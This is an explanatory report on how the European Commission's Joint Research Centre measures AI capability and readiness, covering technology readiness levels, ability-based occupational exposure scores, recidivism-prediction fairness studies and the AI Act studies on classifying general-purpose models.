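# How the European Commission's Joint Research Centre measures AI capability and readiness

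## The two programmes and the readiness scale they borrowed

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the science service of the European Commission, the body that proposes and administers European Union (EU) law. The JRC advises the Commission's policy departments but does not set policy. The Joint Research Centre (2024) dates its founding to 1957, under the Euratom Treaty on nuclear energy. Its scientists now work on almost every area of EU policy, at six sites: Brussels (the headquarters), Geel, Ispra, Karlsruhe, Petten and Seville.

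Since 2018, some of the Joint Research Centre's staff, many of them in Seville, have studied what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, how close AI technologies are to everyday use, and how they affect people and work. Two programmes produced most of this research. HUMAINT, short for "Human behaviour and machine intelligence", began as a temporary project and became a standing team. AI Watch was a monitoring service that ran from 2018 to 2022.

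AI researchers usually compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as labelling photographs or translating sentences, with a scoring rule. The score shows which system did better on those tasks, but a transport ministry may need to know something else, such as whether driverless buses will be on its roads within five years. AI Watch described benchmark scores as useful and fairly easy to obtain. It also wanted to connect them to more general abilities and to effects on society, because policymakers need forecasts early enough to act on them.

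Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that many famous breakthroughs consist of a much-cited paper or a good result on one benchmark, and that neither amounts to a technology ready for use. They gave the example of self-driving cars, which people had announced as imminent but which in 2020 were still taking off "very timidly". They thought observers also underestimated what existing AI could already do.

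In their account, AI is ready for a job only if there is enough data and a clear objective, someone has adapted suitable methods to the field, and deployment is affordable, including the cost of expert knowledge, computing and human oversight. A benchmark score is evidence about the methods, but not about whether a particular hospital has the data or can pay staff to check the output.

### HUMAINT and the Barcelona workshop

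The JRC created its Centre for Advanced Studies in 2016 to bring in outside researchers on subjects that its regular policy work might miss. According to the JRC's brochure about the unit, *CAS Centre for Advanced Studies*, a senior scientist typically leads each project for at most three years, after which the JRC may absorb it into its core research. HUMAINT was one of the first five projects. The others dealt with migration, economic forecasting, digital governance and public communication.

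Emilia Gómez, a researcher from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, led the project from the JRC's Seville site. Gómez was still recruiting the team when the university announced the project in November 2017 in *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT*.

The project opened with a workshop at the university on 5 and 6 March 2018. The participants named in Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC* came from machine learning, computational neuroscience, medical technology, human-computer interaction and music computing, and there were researchers and managers from Telefónica, the bank BBVA and the music service Pandora. Their main task was to draw up a research roadmap on these questions:

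- How does human intelligence compare with machine intelligence?
- What might algorithms do to people's cognitive abilities and to the way they make decisions?
- What will need evaluation, and what will need regulation?

The organisers also wanted to build a community of outside researchers who would keep working with the JRC, and to some extent they succeeded. *Assessing the impact of machine intelligence on human behaviour* (Gómez, Castillo and colleagues, 2018), the proceedings published later that year, has 26 authors. One of them is José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist from Valencia who has co-written much of the JRC's later work on measuring AI.

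The workshop was well timed, because the EU was starting to think about rules for AI and had no agreed way of describing what AI could do. UnBias, a research project that took part, lists the workshop alongside that week's other events in *European Commission initiatives to explore regulatory requirements for AI* (2018). On 7 March the European Parliament held a hearing on the future of AI. On 9 March the Commission's ethics advisers called for a common international framework for AI, and the Commission invited applications for a High-Level Expert Group on AI.

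HUMAINT pursued its broad questions through four studies, which the Joint Research Centre lists in its brochure. One compared human and algorithmic decisions in criminal justice, using assessments of defendants in Catalonia. Another observed how children solved problems and developed trust when interacting with social robots. A third examined the use of AI to recommend and compose music. The fourth, on AI and the tasks people do at work, matters most for measurement because the team needed a way to relate progress in AI research to particular occupations, and chose cognitive abilities as the link.

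By January 2021 the original three years were over, and Gomez Gutierrez, Charisi and colleagues (2021) summed up the project in *HUMAINT*. The JRC kept the team, which now also gives scientific advice for EU policy on AI, according to the JRC's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)*.

### AI Watch and its definition of AI

AI Watch came more directly out of policy. In April 2018 the Commission published a European strategy on AI, which aimed to raise industrial capacity and uptake, prepare for social and economic change, and secure an ethical and legal framework. On 7 December 2018 the Commission and the member states followed it with a Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence. Under the plan, as the Joint Research Centre quotes it, the member states and the Commission were to agree during 2019, with AI Watch's support, on common indicators of AI uptake and development and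 of how well their strategies were working.

The JRC launched AI Watch that same month. It developed the service with the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). The remit covered the EU's industrial and research capacity, member states' AI policies, technical developments and uptake, and AI's impact on growth, jobs, education and society.

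Measuring the technology was only part of this work. The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* now lists reports on AI in the public sector, national strategies and investment as key outcomes, but not the 2020 readiness report. The service stopped in 2022, and its dashboards are still online with data that has not been updated since 2020. Its successor, the Scientific AI Hub, gathers the JRC's current research on AI and supports the Commission's 2025 strategy for AI in science, according to the Joint Research Centre's *About AI Watch*.

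A monitoring service has to decide what to count, and in 2018 there was no standard definition of AI. *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 55 documents from 1955 to 2019: 29 from governments and institutions, 23 from research and 3 from market analysts. Many defined AI by comparison with human intelligence, which is itself hard to define or measure, so most of the definitions were vague and described an ideal rather than something measurable. Still, four features kept coming up: an AI system perceives its environment, processes information, makes decisions with some autonomy, and pursues a goal someone gave it.

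Samoili and colleagues found all four in the High-Level Expert Group's definition of AI and adopted it. Under this definition, AI systems are software, possibly with hardware, that people design to pursue a complex goal. The systems take in data about their surroundings, interpret it or reason about it, and choose the best action. They may follow symbolic rules or learn a numerical model.

This description is reasonable but not much use for sorting thousands of companies and papers, so Samoili and colleagues added a taxonomy and a list of keywords for searching databases. They used text-mining software to extract the keywords from journal articles and company descriptions, then had specialists review the list. The taxonomy has five core domains: reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception. It also covers "transversal" topics, which include robotics, automated vehicles, systems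 of several interacting agents, AI services, and ethics and philosophy.

The 2020 readiness report took its categories from this scheme. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues kept the five core domains, added robotics and social intelligence, and left out ethics and philosophy. These categories suited a time when separate products translated text and recognised faces, but they are an awkward fit for a single model that can do both and also write software.

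The Joint Research Centre published a second edition, *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, in October 2021, after the Commission had proposed the AI Act, its law regulating AI. The new edition included the legal definition from the proposal but kept the taxonomy and keywords, since the analysts still needed to decide what to count as AI in their statistics.

### Who wrote the studies, and on whose behalf

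Gómez, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo appear repeatedly in the measurement work. Gómez and Martínez-Plumed were at the JRC when they wrote the 2020 readiness report, and Martínez-Plumed also belonged to the HUMAINT team. Hernández-Orallo is a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València and, according to the OECD's page *José Hernández-Orallo*, a senior research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge.

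Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had a panel of 16 specialists review their readiness grades. They describe the panel as independent, but ten of its members worked at Hernández-Orallo's university and four at the Commission. This makes the review a weaker check than "independent" suggests, though it does not make the grades wrong.

Both AI Watch reports of 2020 also carry a notice that their scientific output does not imply a Commission policy position. When a JRC report grades a technology as immature, that is its authors' judgement. It has no legal force, and the Commission can ignore it.

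### The nine technology readiness levels

The AI Watch researchers graded maturity using technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale the European Commission already used. NASA developed TRLs in the 1970s to plan its space technology. The US Department of Defense adopted them for procurement in the early 2000s, and the European Space Agency was using them by 2008. In 2010 the Commission advised EU-funded research projects to adopt the scale, and from 2014 it included a slightly adapted version in calls for proposals under Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme. Companies applying for grants and the evaluators of their applications therefore already knew the levels. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote for both groups and for policymakers.

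The scale runs from 1 to 9. At each level the assessor asks whether a particular step has happened, such as demonstrating a prototype in the setting where people will use it. The table shows an imaginary watch that warns its wearer of an irregular heartbeat at each of the nine levels.

| TRL | Official description | Setting | The heartbeat watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Laboratory | Researchers report that light reflected from the wrist varies with the pulse. |
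| 2 | Technology concept formulated | Laboratory | An engineer proposes a watch that would use this to detect irregular rhythms. |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | Laboratory | An algorithm picks out irregular rhythms in stored recordings. |
| 4 | Technology validated in lab | Laboratory | A sensor and the algorithm work together on a bench, with makeshift wiring. |
| 5 | Technology validated in relevant environment | Simulated | The parts work together on an artificial wrist that moves and sweats. |
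| 6 | Technology demonstrated in relevant environment | Simulated | Volunteers wear a prototype on a treadmill in a test room. |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in operational environment | Real operation | Patients wear the prototype at home and at work. |
| 8 | System complete and qualified | Real operation | The final watch passes its tests and a medical regulator certifies it. |
| 9 | Actual system proven in operational environment | Real operation | Customers wear the watch every day and it does its job. |

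Levels 1 to 4 of the scale cover laboratory work, levels 5 and 6 cover tests in a "relevant environment", and levels 7 to 9 cover real operation. A relevant environment simulates the real conditions or comes close to them.

This helps explain why policymakers learned so little from benchmark results. If the algorithm for the watch scores 99% on a benchmark of stored recordings, the watch is still at about TRL 3, because nobody has yet tried it on a moving arm. Raising the score to 99.9% would not by itself raise the level.

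A spacecraft has to pass through the middle levels slowly because testing the real thing is so expensive. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that AI moves from papers and benchmarks to products faster than non-digital technologies do, and a company can release a new program to users without first building a test room. Some disciplines have their own versions of the scale, but the JRC report keeps the nine levels unchanged and uses worked examples to show how they apply to AI.

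Martínez-Plumed and colleagues take "qualified" at TRL 8 to mean, among other things, that regulators have certified the system for use. The heartbeat watch could therefore work perfectly and remain at TRL 7 because the regulator had not finished its review, or because the law had no procedure for approving such a device. The same watch could even be at TRL 7 in one country and TRL 9 in another. Elsewhere, their report places regulatory delays outside its scope, along with costs and social acceptance, which is hard to reconcile with its reading of TRL 8. For any product that needs a licence, such as a car or a medical device, a reader has to check whether a grade of 7 reflects unfinished engineering or missing regulatory approval.

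Grades can also go down. Development does not necessarily end at TRL 9, since wide use may expose flaws or dangers that no trial found. The maker may then have to withdraw the system, and the assessors have to reconsider its level. According to the report, an AI technology must reach TRL 9 before it can transform society, but reaching that level does not guarantee commercial success.

A single grade also doesn't work for a technology that is ready in some settings but not in others. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of driverless trains. These already run on some underground lines and at airports, where the technology is mature because the track is closed and the routes are few. On general railways it may not be ready at all, so "driverless trains" has no single TRL until someone specifies which trains and where. The researchers therefore added a second axis for how general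 a technology is, and plotted it against TRL in what they called readiness-vs-generality charts. On such a chart, driverless trains could have a high TRL at the level that covers only closed lines and a much lower one at the level that also covers general railways.

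## Linking AI benchmarks to human abilities, jobs and decisions, 2018 to 2021

HUMAINT's study of work had to cover the whole labour market, whereas a readiness level describes one technology at a time. The team used cognitive abilities to link AI benchmarks to jobs because matching them directly works in only a few cases. Progress in machine translation matters to translators, but there is no standard benchmark for "advising people", and benchmarks based on Atari games don't correspond to any ordinary occupation.

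Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, built the method from three layers: work tasks, abilities and benchmarks. For example, giving advice requires understanding language, and so does answering questions about a text. Progress in question-answering systems may therefore matter to advisers, even though nobody designed these systems to give advice.

### Tasks, abilities and benchmarks

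The researchers described work using 59 tasks, such as "read letters, memos or e-mails" and "lifting or moving people". Their data came from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and from two surveys that ask workers what they do: the European Working Conditions Survey and the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each of 119 occupations. This average is the task's "intensity" in an occupation, which reflects how much time the task takes or how far the job requires it.

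They drew the 14 abilities from psychology, research on animal cognition, and AI. They kept two abilities separate if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other. The abilities fall into three groups:

- **People:** communication, emotion and self-control, social interaction, and metacognition (knowing one's own limits).
- **Ideas:** comprehension and expression, planning, memory, attention and search, conceptualisation and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning.
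- **Things:** sensorimotor interaction, navigation, visual processing and auditory processing.

Six annotators from a team that covered sociology, cognitive psychology, computer science and economics judged which abilities each task requires. An ability counted only if every instance of the task inherently required it. The annotators voted independently, discussed the results and voted again, which raised their measure of consensus from 81% to 88%. Two votes were enough to link an ability to a task. All six agreed that writing letters requires both comprehension and communication, and none thought that standing requires any of the 14 abilities.

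A group of AI researchers then linked the same abilities to 328 benchmarks. Tolan and colleagues counted how many documents mentioned each benchmark in AI Topics, an archive of research papers, news and blog posts. They called the benchmark's share of all documents its research intensity. They did not use benchmark scores, because points in a video game and translation quality have no common unit.

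### How the layers combine

The calculation has three steps:

1. For each occupation, add up the intensities of all the tasks that require a given ability. Divide by the total for all abilities, so that the occupation's 14 weights add up to 1. Call these weights w.
2. For each ability, add up the research intensities of all the benchmarks that require it. Divide again so that the 14 values add up to 1. Call these values a.
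3. Multiply each weight by the matching value and add up the results.

For an occupation o and abilities j, the formula is:

exposure(o) = Σⱼ w(o, j) × a(j)

The full method also averages related tasks before the first step, so that a kind of work does not get extra weight just because the surveys ask many questions about it. The equation printed for the second step omits the document counts, but the results use them.

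Suppose there are only two tasks, and that writing letters requires comprehension while carrying loads requires sensorimotor interaction. There are also two benchmarks. A reading test requires comprehension and appears in 6% of documents, and robot football requires sensorimotor interaction and appears in 2%. The values of a are then 0.06/0.08 = 0.75 for comprehension and 0.02/0.08 = 0.25 for sensorimotor interaction.

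| | Letters | Loads | Weights (w) | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerk | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70 |
| Warehouse worker | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375 |

If AI systems master the reading test, researchers may lose interest in it. If its share of documents then falls to 2%, both values of a and both exposure scores become 0.5. The clerk's exposure score falls from 0.70 to 0.50 because AI got better at reading. Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that problems attract less attention when they are solved or still far too hard.

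The division in each step also makes the scores purely relative. If research on every benchmark doubled, no occupation's score would change. The method can therefore rank occupations but not measure how fast AI as a whole is advancing.

### Which abilities and occupations scored high

AI research was most intense in visual processing, attention and search, comprehension, conceptualisation, and quantitative reasoning. There was almost none on social interaction or metacognition. Since most occupations rely heavily on abilities that deal with ideas, most of their exposure to AI came through comprehension, attention and search, and conceptualisation.

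Visual processing contributed very little, despite all the research on it, because the annotators rarely judged it strictly necessary for a task. A blind person can read a manual in Braille, for example. The task list also lacked a category for navigation, which probably helps explain why drivers scored low.

The published ranking gives each occupation a percentile. Tolan and colleagues recalculated the ranking after lowering and raising the vote counts by one standard deviation, to see how much it depended on the annotators. The table shows rounded percentiles for a selection of occupations.

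| Occupation | Percentile | With fewer votes | With more votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrotechnology engineers | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| Software developers and analysts | 98 | 99 | 88 |
| General office clerks | 80 | 86 | 66 |
| Locomotive engine drivers | 72 | 97 | 25 |
| Medical doctors | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| Primary school and early childhood teachers | 71 | 70 | 73 |
| Heavy truck and bus drivers | 23 | 30 | 30 |
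| Hotel and restaurant managers | 12 | 8 | 62 |
| Waiters and bartenders | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Street vendors (excluding food) | 1 | 1 | 33 |

Doctors and teachers have stable places in the ranking of occupations by exposure to AI, but hotel managers and locomotive drivers could rank almost anywhere. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed, whereas some economists found that earlier computerisation hurt middle-paid jobs most.

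A high percentile does not mean that AI can do the job or that the job will disappear. Tolan and colleagues left out labour costs, how firms reorganise and the demand for what workers produce. They thought AI would more often help people in exposed occupations than replace them. They also cautioned that research effort, their basic measure, can lead to dead ends, but to interpret the scores they had to assume that intense research leads to useful applications fairly soon.

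That assumption looks weak for language. Comprehension's share of research activity declined slightly between 2008 and 2018, just before large language models made rapid progress in that ability. The paper, published in 2021, does suggest that these models might affect comprehension and communication at work.

The document counts may also be too high for benchmarks whose names are common words. The board game Go has the highest share, at 17% of documents, six times that of the image benchmark ImageNet. Go's share was already about 19% in 2008 and did not rise over the following decade, even though the program AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016. The search probably counted the verb "go". DRIVE, a collection of retinal photographs, also has a higher share than ImageNet, possibly for the same reason. Such errors would inflate the figures for the abilities that these benchmarks require.

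The researchers checked their counts against Google searches for the same benchmarks and found a moderate correlation of 0.43, but ambiguous names would cause the same problem in searches. Their ranking of occupations correlated with three earlier ones, at 0.31 with a ranking based on a rubric for machine learning, 0.37 with one based on patents, and 0.46 with another based on benchmarks. All four rankings were in a sense forecasts, and there was little evidence yet of AI's effects on employment to test them against.

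### Newer measures of exposure

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) examined what people use chatbots for by analysing 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Microsoft's Copilot between January and September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to some of the 332 work activities in O\*NET, separately for what the user wanted and what the AI did. The model's labels agreed only moderately with human labels, but two humans did not agree much better with each other.

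For each occupation, the researchers multiplied four numbers for every activity and added up the results:

applicability = Σ (covered × completed × scope × importance)

"Covered" is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of chatbot use, and 0 otherwise. "Completed" is the share of conversations in which the AI finished the task. "Scope" is the share in which the AI showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. "Importance" is the activity's weight in the occupation. The final score averages the results for user goals and AI actions.

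Both methods put computing and much office work near the top. The JRC ranking was accurate for software developers, whom a better-known set of predictions from the chatbot era had underrated, according to Tomlinson and colleagues. The two methods differ more on sales. Copilot's applicability was high for sales occupations as a group, whereas the JRC ranking put sales and marketing professionals at the 82nd percentile and shop salespersons at the 9th. Communication contributed modestly to the JRC scores, but it was one of the most common and successful uses of Copilot. The correlation with wages was also weak in the Copilot data, at 0.13.

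Usage data has its own bias, because it only covers what people chose to ask one free chatbot. The choice of method also matters. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between observed use of Anthropic's Claude and a score based on written descriptions of tasks, falling to 0.48 among cognitive occupations alone. Researchers using different methods may agree that office work is more exposed than manual work and still disagree about which office jobs are most exposed.

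In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, which Hernández-Orallo also co-authored, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) again used abilities to link AI to work. They argue that usage data only shows how people use current systems, and that expert judgements of what AI can do soon go out of date. Workers, however, know what their own jobs require, and those requirements change slowly.

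Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six fields how important each of 18 capabilities was for their work. Following a method called ADeLe, they used a language model to rate, from 0 to 5, how much of each capability a benchmark question demands. They then estimated the capabilities of six AI systems from the questions each could answer. Their approach replaces the weakest part of the JRC method, since a system's rating depends on its performance instead of on how many people write about a benchmark.

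Prunty and colleagues found that different workplace activities shared a common core of cognitive abilities, and the occupations that Tolan and colleagues compared in detail also had similar ability profiles. The newer scores are still relative, because an employee can rate memory as very important without specifying how good a memory the job needs. A high score therefore identifies a promising task for a trial, but does not show that the AI system can do it.

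### From jobs back to AI research

Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues (2020) introduced the three-layer model in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?*, a year before the journal article, and used it in both directions. In the reverse direction, they started from an occupation, worked out which abilities its tasks require, and then identified which benchmarks test those abilities. A research funder that wanted AI to help office clerks, for example, could use the result to decide what to support.

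To make 328 benchmarks easier to interpret, the researchers sorted them into six clusters, including computer vision, dialogue and interaction, and coordination and planning. The model linked office clerks' work to data extraction, question answering, narratives and social interaction. Across occupations, the researchers found very low correlations between how much the work would call for a benchmark and how much research was being written about it. Computer vision, for example, attracted much research but ranked low for the nine occupations they examined.

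Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that AI research did not match the needs of the labour market. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because their strict rule for linking abilities to tasks excluded vision from much of the work in which people use it. They described the model as "prescriptive", a tool for choosing priorities, and let users change the intensities to simulate other scenarios. The simulations still depend on the assumptions that research effort leads to progress and that engineers can easily combine separate abilities in one system.

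### The AIcollaboratory and competition on benchmarks

The team also wanted a permanent record of what AI systems had achieved. *Methodology to Monitor the Evolution of AI Technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez, 2020) described a database for this purpose, the AIcollaboratory. One part lists AI systems, another lists tests, and a third records the systems' test results. Much of the data came from public collections such as Papers With Code, a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and results.

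On 25 November 2019 the database held 1,800 systems, 581 tasks and 6,720 results. That is an average of fewer than four results per system, and less than 1% of the possible pairs of systems and tasks. The aim was to infer broader capabilities from task scores, which is hard with so few tests per system. Researchers at the time usually built a system for one kind of problem and had little reason to test it on others.

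The plan included annual updates, reports and workshops. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues worried that the project might fade, as many such initiatives do for lack of funding or interest. Their sources were also fragile. One of them, Papers With Code, needed a revival, which Niels (2026) announced in May 2026 in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*.

Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) used data from Papers With Code to study who sets benchmark records. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, they traced the links between the researchers and institutions behind about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks. Groups that combined different kinds of institution and kept working on a benchmark were more likely to beat the record. A new record was often a turning point for other groups in the same community. Activity on a benchmark therefore partly reflects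 how researchers respond to their rivals, which is another reason not to treat it as a direct measure of progress. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending the results to other benchmarks. The first author had funding from AI Watch.

### Predicting reoffending in Catalonia

HUMAINT's research on decisions examined predictions of whether young offenders in Catalonia would reoffend, where an error could do serious harm. *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019) used data on hundreds of cases to compare machine-learning models with SAVRY, a structured assessment in which a professional rates a young person on a fixed list of factors.

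The models predicted reoffending slightly better, scoring 0.71 on a standard measure of accuracy against 0.64 for SAVRY. This measure is the probability that a method gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5. But SAVRY, unlike the models, was generally fair on three measures of how a method treats different groups.

A follow-up, *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (2020), tested two possible causes of unfairness towards foreigners and women. The first was that some groups reoffended more often than others. If a model learns this pattern, it may give higher risk scores to members of those groups who will never reoffend. The second was that a model might base its prediction on a person's group, or on something closely related to it. Both could produce unequal results, and correcting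 for either did not guarantee fairness.

Gómez and Castillo, quoted in Biotech Spain's *Can algorithms effectively predict if a young person will reoffend*, recommended using such algorithms critically and together with justice experts. The experiments compared only predictions, so they cannot show whether a judge who saw a model's score would make better or fairer decisions.

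## Measuring general-purpose models for the AI Act, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023 the Council of the EU and the European Parliament agreed on the AI Act. By then one language model could translate, write software and answer medical questions, so lawmakers could not regulate it by a single intended purpose. The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

The Act defines a GPAI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for risk of large-scale harm from the most capable or most widely used models, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model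 against theft.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

These definitions do not specify how many tasks make a wide range, or how well a model must perform them. Article 51 of the EU AI Act calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" but names none. It sets one numerical threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. Providers can contest the presumption.

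### Six studies for the AI Office

After the political agreement, JRC staff and two outside experts examined the technical questions in the GPAI chapter and concluded that they needed more research. From September 2024 to June 2025 the JRC ran a pool of 15 outside experts, in collaboration with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the GPAI rules. On 14 October 2025 the Joint Research Centre announced the six resulting studies:

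- *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) covers how to count the computation used in training, check providers' figures and update the legal threshold.
- *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model is general-purpose.
- *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) considers when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one.
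- *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines benchmark scores to pick out the most capable models.
- *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) assesses tests of harmful behaviour.
- *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting a model's direct users, because a bias that hardly matters in one conversation could influence society when millions of people use the model.

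The JRC's editors note that the studies give the opinions of their authors, not those of the Commission or the editors.

### Four abilities out of fourteen

Nobody can list every task that a general-purpose model might perform, so Burden and colleagues define generality as competence across several broad abilities. They take these abilities directly from HUMAINT's research on jobs, selecting four from the list of 14 by Tolan and colleagues:

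- **Attention and search:** finding the relevant items in a stream of information.
- **Comprehension and expression:** extracting meaning from language or other material, and expressing ideas.
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples, and learning from instructions or demonstrations.
- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** working with numbers and rules to reach new conclusions.

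Burden and colleagues regard these as a minimum and accept that other choices would be reasonable. For example, they left out sensorimotor interaction because a model can do much intellectual work without a body. A short list also makes testing cheaper for developers.

The four selected abilities suit language models fairly well. All were among the five that Tolan and colleagues had found most prominent in AI research. Planning, social interaction and metacognition are missing, so a model could pass without being able to organise a long piece of work or notice its own mistakes. Planning matters more now that people use models as agents to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

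### How ADeLe turns answers into ability scores

To measure the four abilities, Burden and colleagues recommend the Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe) procedure, which all four of them had helped to develop and which Prunty and colleagues later applied to workplace tasks. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers write a rubric for each ability, describing what a question at each level of demand looks like.
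2. A language model uses the rubrics to rate every question. The ADeLe collection contains more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks, and human reviewers have checked the automated ratings.
3. The model under test answers the questions, and the evaluators work out its success rate at each level of demand.
4. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

A question can demand little searching but a lot of reasoning. When evaluators measure reasoning at level 3, they leave out every question that demands more than level 3 of any other ability. Otherwise a model might fail a logic puzzle because it misunderstood the wording, and the evaluators would wrongly attribute the failure to poor reasoning.

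For an ability d, the score is the level l at which:

P(success | demand for d = l, all other demands ≤ l) = 0.5

Suppose a model answers 90% of the eligible reasoning questions at level 2, 70% at level 3 and 30% at level 4. Its success rate passes 50% about halfway between levels 3 and 4, so its reasoning score is roughly 3.5.

An ordinary benchmark can no longer distinguish between good models once they all score close to 100%. With ADeLe, evaluators can add harder questions and keep the same scale. The ratings also help predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. These predictions routinely score 0.85 or higher on the measure that HUMAINT used for its reoffending models, where guessing scores 0.5.

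The scale has not yet been calibrated against human performance. Burden and colleagues want about one person in 10 to be able to solve a level 1 question, one in 100 a level 2 question, and so on. Checking level 5 directly would take around 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. The calibration would also depend on who took part, since science graduates would make the same questions look easier.

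### Combining the scores

The simplest measure of generality is the average of the four ability scores:

generality = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

A regulator would choose a threshold and treat any model above it as general-purpose. Burden and colleagues also consider the geometric and harmonic means, which penalise an uneven model more heavily, and a rule that counts how many abilities reach a threshold.

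Take an imaginary model with scores of 5, 4, 4 and 2:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (5 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 4 | 3.75 |
| Geometric mean | (5 × 4 × 4 × 2)^(1/4) | 3.56 |
| Harmonic mean | 4 / (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2) | 3.33 |
| Abilities at 4 or above | 5, 4 and 4 | 3 out of 4 |

With a threshold of 3.5, this model is general-purpose by the first two means but not by the harmonic mean. With a threshold of 4, it fails on all three means but passes a rule that requires three abilities out of four.

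The choice of mean hardly mattered for real models, because their scores were fairly even, so Burden and colleagues favour the arithmetic mean as the simplest. The choice of threshold mattered much more. The team tested 15 models, including several small Qwen models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The table gives the arithmetic means for a selection, and the last row counts all 15.

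| Model | Mean score | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 3.68 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
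| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Models that pass, out of 15* | | *8* | *4* | *1* |

Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, but they describe 4.0 as a good match for what regulators expect and for what people intuitively consider general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that qualifies at this level, although it scores only 3.90 in their own results.

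If a threshold of 4.0 were the only legal test, OpenAI would have had no GPAI duties for GPT-4o, the model behind a chatbot that people used for a very wide range of tasks. It would also be a strange standard for "competently" performing a task, because under the planned human calibration only about one person in 10,000 could solve a level 4 question. A threshold of 3.5 gives more sensible results for these 15 models, although none of them generate images or video.

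Burden and colleagues are also open to requiring competence in only three of the four abilities, since even the best models have blind spots. When they experimented with such rules, however, they counted six scores, because they split comprehension from expression and logical from quantitative reasoning. A final version would have to specify whether each pair counts as one ability or two.

### Finding the most capable models

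The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose ranking models on a set of benchmarks and setting the threshold at a reference model chosen by the regulator. They illustrated this with 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take an expert over half an hour), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (programming).

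They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. With each benchmark result expressed as a fraction of 1, the formula is:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, had results of 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. These give it a score of about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights, and any model that scores at least as high would have high-impact capabilities. Nine of the 33 models met this standard, including GPT-4o.

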